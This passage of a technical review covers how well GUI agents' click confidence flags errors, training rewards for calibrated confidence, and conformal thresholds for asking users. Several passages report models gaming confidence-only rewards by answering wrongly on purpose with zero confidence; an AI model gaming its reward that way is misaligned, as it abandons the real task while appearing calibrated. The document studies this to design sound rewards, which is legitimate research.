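| Agreement with the main click, alone or with token probability (3) | 0.797 | 0.769 | 0.826 | 0.735 |
| Attention (3) | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.795 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence and P(True) (3) | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.604 | 0.563 |
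| Reworded instruction or altered image (2) | 0.698 | 0.690 | 0.734 | 0.591 |

Picking the best method of each kind after seeing the results favours kinds with more methods. Hidden states still beat repeated clicks on all four models, with five methods against six. A hidden-state method came first in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and SAPLMA by itself scored between 0.762 and 0.889 in all 16. Repeated clicks were much less dependable. On ScreenSpot-Pro with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best repeated-click method scored only 0.505, while SAPLMA scored 0.889 on the same clicks.

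The plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.48 over the 16 combinations, no better than guessing, and the relative version averaged 0.80. Hidden states therefore contain information about errors, but an unfamiliar hidden state is not by itself a sign that a click is wrong.

For a fixed model, the best methods on one dataset were usually the best on another. Kumar and colleagues ranked all 27 methods by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset. The average correlation between rankings was 0.79 across datasets for the same model, and 0.69 across models on the same dataset. Probes are therefore a good choice in general. But Kumar and colleagues trained a new probe for each dataset, so their results don't show whether a probe trained on shopping pages would work on a spreadsheet. A developer who adds a new application will probably need to label some clicks there first.

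Good ranking also did not guarantee accurate probabilities. On OSWorld-G, several hidden-state methods had an expected calibration error above 0.40 even after isotonic regression, though none of these was the best-ranking hidden-state method for its model. The same method was best at both detecting wrong clicks and indicating how far off they were in only 2 of the 16 combinations.

The labels behind all these AUROC values are imperfect too. Yuan and colleagues judged that 14.4% of the web clicks that ScreenSpot-v2 counts as wrong would have done what the user asked, compared with about 1% on phones and desktops. A signal that correctly gives such a click high confidence gets a lower AUROC as a result. Kumar and colleagues allowed clicks to miss the target box by up to 10 pixels and found the same best method everywhere, but that allowance doesn't correct the label when a click lands on a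 link elsewhere on the page that does the same thing.

### What remains through an interface

Commercial interfaces do not provide the signals that did best. According to Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI has removed token probabilities from its reasoning models, Google has turned them off for Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic has never offered them. None of the three provides hidden states or attention. That left eight methods to test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares two ways of asking for confidence with the share of five repeated clicks that land near the original.

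| Model and dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, stated with the click | AUROC, stated in two stages | AUROC, agreement of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.870 | 0.556 | 0.618 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.367 | 0.711 | 0.674 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.4, OSWorld-G | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.770 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4, UI-Vision-EG | 0.485 | 0.723 | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.452 | 0.524 | 0.648 | 0.508 |
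| Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.341 | 0.695 | 0.604 | 0.731 |
| Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-G | 0.363 | 0.478 | 0.549 | 0.616 |
| Sonnet 4.6, UI-Vision-EG | 0.369 | 0.516 | 0.520 | 0.651 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.447 | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.596 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.313 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OSWorld-G | 0.311 | 0.880 | 0.806 | 0.659 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, UI-Vision-EG | 0.444 | 0.636 | 0.740 | 0.791 |

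Stated confidence ranged from slightly worse than guessing to nearly perfect at showing which clicks were wrong. It was the best of the eight methods in half the rows, and agreement between clicks was best in the other half.

### Is Gemini's 0.966 a measure of doubt?

The highest value in the benchmark comes with a suspiciously low accuracy. Gemini was right on only 44.7% of the ScreenSpot-V2 tasks, while the strongest open models that Yuan and colleagues evaluated score 93–96%. Gemini can do much harder visual work, so it is unlikely to miss more than half of the plainly labelled buttons on everyday screens.

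Kumar and colleagues looked at the 273 of 300 tasks that had a score from Gemini and noticed that nearly all the scores were 0 or 1. They converted confidence into risk, so a risk of 1 means no confidence.

| Group | Tasks | Average risk | Right clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 125 | 0.059 | 95.2% |
| High risk | 148 | 1.000 | 2.0% |

The group a click belongs to is enough on its own to give an AUROC of 0.968. The reported value therefore comes entirely from this split, and smaller differences in Gemini's confidence add nothing.

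Kumar and colleagues conclude that the confidence is informative, but their notes on the format of the replies suggest another explanation. They wanted coordinates as fractions between 0 and 1, while Gemini normally uses a grid that runs to 1,000, and about 10% of its clicks mixed the two scales. About half of its replies also left out the confidence. According to the notes, the program recorded these as missing, but if it had done so for half of the replies here, only about 150 tasks would have a score, not 273. The high-risk group makes up 54% of the scored tasks, close to the share of replies without a confidence. Perhaps the program counted a missing confidence as zero, and the same replies also contained faulty clicks.

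The two-stage method's score of 0.959 suggests a second explanation, that Gemini was given coordinates on the wrong scale and correctly rated them as very unlikely to be right. Under either explanation, the score reflects faulty replies more than doubt about which button to press. Ordinary code can catch a missing number or an out-of-range coordinate without a confidence measure.

A formatting fault has not been shown to explain these results. It doesn't obviously explain why slightly altering the image and checking whether the click moved gave an AUROC of 0.875. Recomputing the AUROC on well-formed replies alone would show whether it does. The low-risk group has only six wrong clicks, too few to show how well Gemini's confidence would rank the clicks in that group.

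Other results suggest that the low accuracy is a product of the test. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) reports 59.9% for its own model on ScreenSpot-Pro, close to the 58.3% that Kumar and colleagues measured. But it lists Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7%, more than double the 31.3% of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in ARGUS. Some of this gap may arise because ARGUS allows only one attempt, without tools. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7% under that rule but 85.4% when it could repeatedly crop and enlarge the screenshot. Developers usually want the more accurate setup, where the model's confidence may behave differently.

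On UI-Vision-EG, where Gemini was about as accurate as GPT-5.4, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.636. On OSWorld-G the AUROC was 0.880, but Gemini's accuracy was less than half of GPT-5.4's, so the same doubt applies there. The AUROC of confidence stated with the click averages 0.61 over the eight rows without Gemini and 0.597 for the two general Qwen models, so the apparent advantage of closed models almost disappears.

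Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 45.2% of ScreenSpot-V2, another implausibly low figure, but neither its stated confidence nor repeated clicks helped identify its errors. These results would be consistent with a constant fault in how the test reads or scales the coordinates. Repeated clicks would then all miss in the same way, and the model's confidence in its choice of button would be reasonable.

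### Choosing a signal for a closed model

Testing methods on an open model may not show a developer which one will work best on a closed model. For each dataset, Kumar and colleagues compared how the eight methods ranked on the larger Qwen model with how they ranked on each closed model. The correlation averaged +0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.37. The small number of methods doesn't explain the low correlation, since the same eight gave an average correlation of 0.62 between open models.

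Individual correlations varied widely around the average. The correlation between the rankings for Qwen and Sonnet 4.6 was +0.88 on UI-Vision-EG, while that between Qwen and GPT-5.4 was −0.76 on OSWorld-G. Single correlations are noisy with only eight methods to rank, and faulty replies may have distorted some of the rankings. Still, the rankings for the closed models barely agreed with each other either, with an average correlation of +0.13 over all pairs of rows. The best method for GPT-5.4 on one test set may therefore be a poor choice for Gemini, or even for GPT-5.4 in another application.

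A developer who sees only the agent's replies should first check that each one contains a complete click on the right scale, then label clicks from their own application as right or wrong and compare a few signals that need little computation. This comparison needs many labelled clicks. With 100 right and 100 wrong clicks, chance alone typically moves an AUROC of 0.70 by about 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences in the table. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the developer would have to label about 2,000 clicks to find 100 wrong ones.

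Having the model state its confidence along with the click adds almost no expense or delay, while having it choose the click several times multiplies both. Averaging two signals beat the best single signal in 10 of 36 trials on the closed models, so a combination is worth testing but is not a safe default. *GroundCascade* (2026) proposes getting a second model's opinion on selected clicks. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that a click is right if they tend to pick the same wrong button, as the models in *ConClick* often did.

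### How large a circle would contain the target?

A confidence score doesn't show where the right target might be, so Kumar and colleagues also drew a circle around each click, large enough to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. They set the radius to the 90th percentile of the distances from click to target in a calibration set.

The radius for the open models ranged from 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-V2 and from 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. Even the smallest radius on ScreenSpot-Pro gives a circle 1,666 pixels across, more than three-quarters of the height of a 4K screen. In the shop, a circle of either size would cover both buttons and much of the page.

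The circles are so large because wrong clicks usually land on some other element far from the target. POINTS-GUI-G-8B was right on 58.3% of the ScreenSpot-Pro tasks, so a circle that covers 90% of cases has to be wide enough to cover most of its wrong clicks too. A circle also covers everything between two likely buttons. A short list of candidate buttons would be more useful in a question to the user.

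Kumar and colleagues also made the circle smaller for confident clicks and larger for doubtful ones. This reduced the average radius for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G from 743 to 481 pixels, and for UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro from 1,469 to 1,076. They report reductions of 40–60% in the abstract, but the examples in the main text range from 20% to 35%. A circle with a 481-pixel radius is still too large for a user to see which button the agent is unsure about.

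### Newer models make fewer mistakes

Newer models have superseded all three closed models in ARGUS. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 97.9% on ScreenSpot-V2, 93.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 86.7% on OSWorld-G. In ARGUS, GPT-5.4 scored 87.0%, 36.7% and 66.7% on these benchmarks, though under a different protocol. *GroundAnything* also marks some low scores as doubtful because the prompt may not have suited the model, including Kimi-K2.6's 52.4% on ScreenSpot-V2. Gemini's 44.7% in ARGUS is doubtful for the same reason.

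Yu and colleagues measured only accuracy, and comparable tests of confidence in clicks do not seem to exist yet for the newest closed models. ScreenSpot-V2 would be poorly suited to such a test, because 97.9% accuracy on its 1,272 tasks leaves only about 27 clicks scored as wrong, and some of those would probably work if an agent made them.

Higher accuracy also changes how useful a confidence signal is. With the shop's threshold of 0.96, an agent that is right on 97.9% of its clicks does better by always acting than by always asking. At GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on OSWorld-G, always asking is better, and the agent can spare the user most of the questions only if it has a signal that identifies the safe clicks.

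## Can training make stated confidence reliable?

A developer who can retrain a model can reward it for stating its confidence more accurately. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stating 100% confidence never lowers the score. Several newer methods add a second reward that rises as the stated confidence gets closer to the answer's score of 1 or 0.

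### Why honest confidence earns the most

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence *q*. The Brier score penalises the model by the squared difference between *q* and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For a click that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.70 and 0.27 for a stated confidence of 0.95.

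Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the average penalty for the same click would be 0.42 at a stated confidence of 0.70 but only 0.30 at a stated confidence of 1, so the model would learn to overstate its confidence.

The Brier penalty is also lower when confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. Suppose half of an agent's clicks are right 90% of the time and the other half 30%. Stating 0.6 for all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.15. But the penalty depends only on the stated confidence and the outcome, so a model can reduce it by recognising which kinds of task it often fails. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that trained confidence hardly depends on the model's own reasoning.

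### RLCR and ConfTuner

A model rewarded only for its confidence has an easy way to avoid the penalty, which is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined the two rewards in a method for text models called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With *Y* as the outcome, the reward is

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2.$$

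If the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². This rises with *p*, so the expected reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states that probability.

The proof depends on how the two parts of the reward are weighted. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 0.5. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of success then earns −0.08 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

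Damani and colleagues saw this failure when they removed the reward for correctness. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in 0% accuracy and a perfect ECE of 0. A logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, caused the same collapse in a small guessing game. It did not do so on real questions, where accuracy was only slightly lower than with the Brier penalty (59.5% against 62.1%). So even when a reward favours deliberate failure, training may not produce it.

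In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence for an answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The table includes a classifier, a second copy of the model trained to predict whether the first copy's answer is right.

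| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Rewarding correctness alone left the stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed much of this but lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward. The classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, and in a second experiment on mathematics it ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67), but it needs a second large model.

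The average ECE of 0.21 on new tasks combines errors in opposite directions. On common-sense questions, the RLCR model was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence. On questions about obscure facts, it was right 12.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, which must be mostly overconfidence. Its average confidence was therefore roughly 61% on the common-sense questions and 46% on the obscure ones, a difference in the right direction but far smaller than the difference in accuracy.

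Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the Brier score without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the training program reads the probability *q*ᵢ that it gives to writing each confidence *i* from 0 to 100. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(Y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90% or 20%, the loss is 0.425. If it were certain to write 20%, the loss would be 0.04. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

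This training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. It reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA from 0.480 to 0.041, but the model's average accuracy over five datasets fell by about two points. When Li and colleagues trained the model on school mathematics instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231, so much of the benefit depended on the kind of question used in training.

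ConfTuner can also help a developer whose main model is closed. Li and colleagues trained Llama to state confidence in answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama's confidence had an ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own, but its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.628 compared with 0.595. These tests all used text, and nobody seems to have trained a second model in this way to state confidence in a closed model's clicks.

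### Separate rewards for seeing and reasoning

VL-Calibration, in which a model rates its description of an image and its reasoning separately, extends RLCR. A program can check the answer against a known solution, but there is no such solution for the description. Xiao and colleagues therefore use two measurements to estimate how certain the description is.

For the first, the training program hides a random 80% of the image and recomputes the probabilities of the words in the description. If the probabilities barely change, the model could have written much the same description without looking. The average change, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is *D*. The second measurement is the average entropy of the words with the whole image visible, *H*, which is high when the model wavers between several words. Apart from a tiny constant that avoids the logarithm of zero, the visual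 certainty is

$$S = \log D - \log H.$$

The program then compares *S* with the scores of the other descriptions in the same training batch and converts it to a target between 0 and 1. An average description gets 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation above average gets 0.73. Because the target is relative, many descriptions would still get a target below 0.5 in a batch where every description was accurate.

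A wrong description can also get a high target. If a model misreads "Cancel item" as "Cancel order", its description may still depend heavily on the image and have low entropy. When Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 descriptions, *S* separated the right ones from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which is useful for training but well short of a reliable label.

The model's overall confidence is the harmonic mean of its two scores. If it gives its description 4 out of 10 and its reasoning 9, the overall confidence is about 0.55, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary average. Writing *c* for this overall confidence, *v* for the visual score and *t* for the visual target, the reward is

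$$R = Y - 2(c - Y)^2 - 0.4(v - t)^2.$$

If the answer is wrong and the visual target is 0.27, the model's reward is −0.62. If the model had also rated its description 9 out of 10, its overall confidence would have been 0.9 and its reward −1.78.

The penalty on overall confidence counts double here, which violates the condition in RLCR's proof. Ignoring the small visual term, an attempt with less than a 50% chance of success gets a lower average reward than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Accuracy still rose, so the models did not learn to answer wrongly on purpose, perhaps because the training also penalises large departures from the original model. A developer who uses the same reward weights for tasks that the model usually fails should still monitor accuracy.

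Training makes the words in an attempt less likely when that attempt scores below average for its question. VL-Calibration also strengthens this effect by up to 10% for the least certain words in the description and weakens it by up to 10% for the most certain.

The table shows what each part added for Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on 12,000 problems and averaged over thirteen benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
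|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from hiding the image only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, plus the adjustment for individual words | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

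Using both measurements for the visual target improved the ranking but not the ECE. It also kept training stable, because the model's word choices became too rigid with entropy alone and too random with the hidden image alone. Combining the scores with an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean also changed the result, giving a final ECE of 0.145.

About two-thirds of the fall in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 comes from more accurate answers. The untrained model was right 52% of the time, and if its calibration error was nearly all overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 94%. If the trained model had still stated 94%, its higher accuracy alone would have lowered ECE to about 0.21. The rest of the fall came from changes in the model's stated confidence.

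Xiao and colleagues also examined 1,000 responses by hand. When the model was wrong but still fairly confident, the most common cause of the error was misreading something in the image or describing something that wasn't there.

### Rewarding a click for its position

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *HyperClick*, which they revised in 2026, applied the Brier score to clicks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write a coordinate followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. Instead of comparing the confidence with a plain right or wrong, they compare it with a target that depends on where the click lands. For a button of width *w* and height *h* centred at (*μ*ₓ, *μ*ᵧ), a click at (*x*, *y*) inside the button has the target

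$$t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{(w/4)^2} + \frac{(y-\mu_y)^2}{(h/4)^2}\right]\right),$$

and a click outside has a target of 0. On a button 120 pixels wide, a click in the centre has a target of 1. The target is 0.61 for a click 30 pixels to one side, about 0.14 for one just inside the middle of the left or right edge, and 0 for one just beyond it.

The training program gives the model the sum of three rewards. The first is for replying in the required format. The second is 1 if the click lands inside the button and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 − (*c* − *t*)², where *c* is the stated confidence.

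On ScreenSpot-Pro's tasks in professional software, HyperClick's expected calibration error was 0.249, compared with 0.481, 0.589 and 0.631 for three models without this training. As with VL-Calibration, part of the difference probably comes from accuracy, which was 48.2% for the 7B version of HyperClick and 22.5% for the model it started from.

Without the reward for hitting the button, the model learned to click outside it and state zero confidence, and accuracy fell to 2.1%. A model that misses and states 0 earns the full confidence reward of 1, while a model that hits the button half the time and states 0.5 earns only 0.75. With the reward for a hit added, the model that hits half the time earns 1.25 on average, more than the 1 it would earn by missing deliberately.

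The 2025 version of the paper reported 48.0% accuracy for a model trained with the confidence reward alone. The revised figure is easier to believe because it agrees with the arithmetic and with the collapse Damani and colleagues saw in text.

### Click quality is not a probability

HyperClick's target measures how good a click is, and Zhang and colleagues do not intend it as an absolute probability. Suppose an agent is certain which button to press but tends to land a quarter of the button's width from the centre. Its ideal confidence is 0.61, although all its clicks are right. The ideal confidence is also 0.61 for an agent that aims at the exact centre but picks the right button only 61% of the time.

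The shop's threshold of 0.96 is a probability of being right, so a developer can't compare it directly with this score. Fitting the score to outcomes on a calibration set would turn it into a probability but could not separate the two kinds of click. If the two kinds were equally common, both would get a probability of about 0.80, and the agent would ask about the clicks that were certain to be right as well as the doubtful ones.

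The 2025 version reports how often clicks were right when the stated confidence reached a given level.

| Model | All clicks | Confidence at least 0.5 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 38.3% | 29.5% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 37.6% | 37.5% | 37.4% | 39.3% |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
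| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 61.3% | 71.2% | 78.7% |

Raising the threshold did almost nothing for the three models without the training. For HyperClick it removed many of the wrong clicks, though the table does not show how many clicks were left. More than a fifth of HyperClick's clicks with confidence of at least 0.95 were still wrong. If a wrong click wastes 100 minutes, acting on these clicks loses about 21 minutes on average, compared with 4 for asking. If a wrong click wastes 10 minutes, acting is slightly better, losing about 2.1 minutes compared with 2.2 for asking (2 for the question and 0.2 for the user's occasional wrong answers).

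A developer who needs a probability could use a target of 1 for any click inside the button and 0 for any click outside. The model then does best by stating its chance of hitting the button. In the 2025 version, this target gave 47.7% accuracy, only about eight fewer correct tasks out of 1,581 than the target that peaks at the centre. The paper reports only accuracy for this variant, so whether its confidence would be better calibrated remains to be tested.

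The score also varies when the model rates the same click again. Zhang and colleagues had the model state its confidence in each click eight times, with some randomness, and found an average variance of about 0.02, which they consider stable. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14, enough to move many clicks across a threshold. Turning off the randomness would make the score repeatable but wouldn't make it more accurate.

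In a few examples, they also inserted other coordinates into the model's reply and had the model rate those. Its confidence was high around the correct button and close to zero elsewhere. This suggests that the stated confidence depends on both the screenshot and the proposed click, unlike the nearly constant scores that some untrained models state.

### New applications, new tasks and larger models

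The Brier penalty makes honest confidence the best strategy across the training tasks, but does not guarantee it on other tasks. HyperClick's training screenshots came mostly from public collections of web, phone and desktop screens, so its ECE of 0.249 gives some evidence of its calibration on unfamiliar professional software. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy for the other six benchmarks, and without a calibration figure for familiar screens, it is hard to tell how much calibration worsened on unfamiliar ones.

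The choice of training tasks may have made HyperClick overconfident on hard software. The researchers selected reinforcement learning tasks that Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed at first but solved in at least one of eight further attempts. This leaves out tasks the model can't solve, which are probably common in professional software and are where an agent most needs to state low confidence. The tests also cover only single clicks, not the choice of what to do next in a longer task.

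VL-Calibration reports mixed results on new kinds of question. On MMMU-Pro, the benchmark of academic subjects, the trained 4B model's ECE was still 0.335, almost the same as the 0.340 of the best earlier method. The model was right 45.8% of the time, so its stated confidence probably averaged close to 80%. The 8B model did better, with an ECE of 0.220. Both models' confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.610 to 0.735 for the 4B model and from 0.579 to 0.740 for the 8B model. For deferral, poor calibration is less serious than poor separation, because a developer can still recalibrate the numbers.

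However, better ranking does not always carry over to other benchmarks. On A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about photographs, the training raised the 4B model's AUROC from 0.584 to 0.695. AUROC hardly changed on the two additional benchmarks Yang and colleagues tried, one of which also asks about everyday photographs.

The gains also depend on the model. Training for correctness alone gave OLMo-2-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B similar ECEs on HotpotQA (0.38 and 0.36), whereas training with RLCR gave 0.09 and 0.23. Among clicks with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, the smaller HyperClick model was right more often than the larger one, even though it was less accurate overall.

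VL-Calibration still works on Qwen3-VL-30B, the largest vision-language model tested, which had an accuracy of 80.3% and an ECE of 0.082 after training. Xiao and colleagues did not test models of 70 billion parameters or more, and outside researchers can't apply this training to the leading closed models. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence was hardly better at separating correct answers from mistakes. AUROC was 0.763 with 4 billion parameters, 0.764 with 8 billion and 0.767 with 30 billion.

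## Can a threshold for asking guarantee a maximum error rate?

Training can make stated confidence more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate. Some statistical methods can guarantee, for example, that at most 5% of the clicks an agent makes without asking will be wrong. They take any score the model provides, compare it with known outcomes in a calibration set, and choose a threshold for asking. The guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated, though the agent may then have to ask about nearly everything.

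### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose an agent gives each possible action a probability, and the developer will accept a set that misses the right action in a share *ε* of cases. The developer collects *N* examples with known answers and computes a nonconformity score for each, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action. The threshold *q̂* is the *k*-th smallest of these scores, where

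$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

In a new case, the set keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − *q̂*.

With 19 examples and *ε* = 0.10, *k* is 18. Suppose the model gave the right action a probability of 0.06 in its worst example and 0.22 in its second worst. The 18th smallest score is then 0.78, so the set includes every action with a probability of at least 0.22. On the shop's page, the agent gives "Cancel order" 0.55, "Cancel item" 0.38 and "Contact seller" 0.07. The first two are in the set, so the agent asks the user to choose between them. On a page where one button gets 0.95, only that button is in the set, and the agent clicks it.

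If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are ranked. The set misses the right action only if the new score ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance of happening. Because this proof depends only on the ranking, the model's probabilities don't need to be accurate. If they are poor, more actions pass the threshold and the agent asks more often.

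A strict guarantee needs enough examples. With fewer than 19 examples for *ε* = 0.05, or fewer than 99 for *ε* = 0.01, *k* is larger than *N*, so the set has to include every action.

The guaranteed error rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set gives a threshold that misses the right action more often than that rate. To be 99% sure of covering the right action at least 85% of the time with 400 calibration examples, a developer must aim for about 89%.

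### KnowNo: a robot that asks when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person. In its method, KnowNo, a language model reads a text description of the scene and the user's instruction, then proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and its probabilities for the five letters are the options' scores. If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the options that passed. For example, if a user tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should keep both options and ask.

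One comparison method, Simple Set, selects options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a target. It doesn't use a calibration set. The researchers adjusted the target so that Simple Set's plans succeeded as often as KnowNo's in simulation. The table gives results for real robots. Plan success means choosing the right steps, and task success means also carrying them out.

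| Task and method | Plan success | Task success | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | 62% | 51% | never |
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | never |

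KnowNo met its target for plans in both experiments and asked less often than Simple Set, though the robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover physical failures such as dropped objects, which explains why task success in the kitchen was 11 points lower than plan success.

In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo succeeded no more often than a robot would have by asking about a random 67% of the tasks and showing the person every option. Such a robot would have succeeded in 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62, or about 87%, of them. One reason may be that KnowNo's questions sometimes left out the right option, in which case the person could only stop the robot. The guarantee on the error rate held, but the model's probabilities were of little use for choosing which tasks to ask about.

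Ren, Dixit and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 as the language model, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content. The plan success rate stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks.

KnowNo's target also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. In the kitchen, it acted alone on 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans failed. If all the failures came from tasks where it didn't ask, 39% of the plans it carried out alone were wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If 2% of the answers were wrong, plan success would fall by up to 1.3 percentage points.

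*Introspective Planning* (2024) has the language model explain which options fit the instruction before it chooses a letter. In the paper's examples, KnowNo once acted when it should have asked and once asked needlessly, while the version with explanations kept more suitable options.

### From text descriptions to images

KnowNo assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, so it can fail if an object detector mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one. Later methods apply conformal prediction to a model that sees the images.

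In Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Explore until Confident*, a robot moves through a home to answer a question with four options, such as where the user left a black suitcase. It keeps looking until one answer remains, so exploration takes the place of asking a person. At each stop, a VLM gives a probability *p*(*a*) to each answer *a* and a relevance *r* to the current view. The score is

$$r\,\big(p(a) - 1\big),$$

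and an answer drops out for good if its score falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is −0.5 and an answer has a probability of 0.02. In a view of a blank wall with a relevance of 0.1, its score is −0.098 and it stays. In a clear view of the bedroom with a relevance of 0.9, its score is −0.882 and it drops out. An uninformative picture therefore can't rule out an answer, however low its probability.

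The researchers used 300 simulated scenarios for calibration and 200 for testing. The robot's accuracy levelled off at around 60% even when it explored for the full time allowed, mostly because the VLM gave wrong answers about objects it had seen. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the set of remaining answers, because the robot has to guess if several remain when time runs out. The method also needs token probabilities, so the researchers could not use GPT-4V, the strongest VLM at the time.

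*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates uncertainty about what is in the image from uncertainty about the plan. If uncertainty about the image is high, the robot looks again. This step, combined with additional training on cases where the model was confident, made plans meet the task's rules up to 5% more often.

One method scores an image by finding the threshold that would leave only the most likely object in the prediction set, then calculating how often that threshold would have kept the right object for the calibration images. The method treats this score as a lower bound on the chance of being right. But the proof of conformal prediction requires a threshold fixed in advance, and this one changes with each image. Suppose the two most likely objects have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. If the right object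 had a probability above 0.40 in 88% of the calibration images, this image scores 0.88, even though the model barely distinguishes between the two objects.

### How SafeGround scores a click

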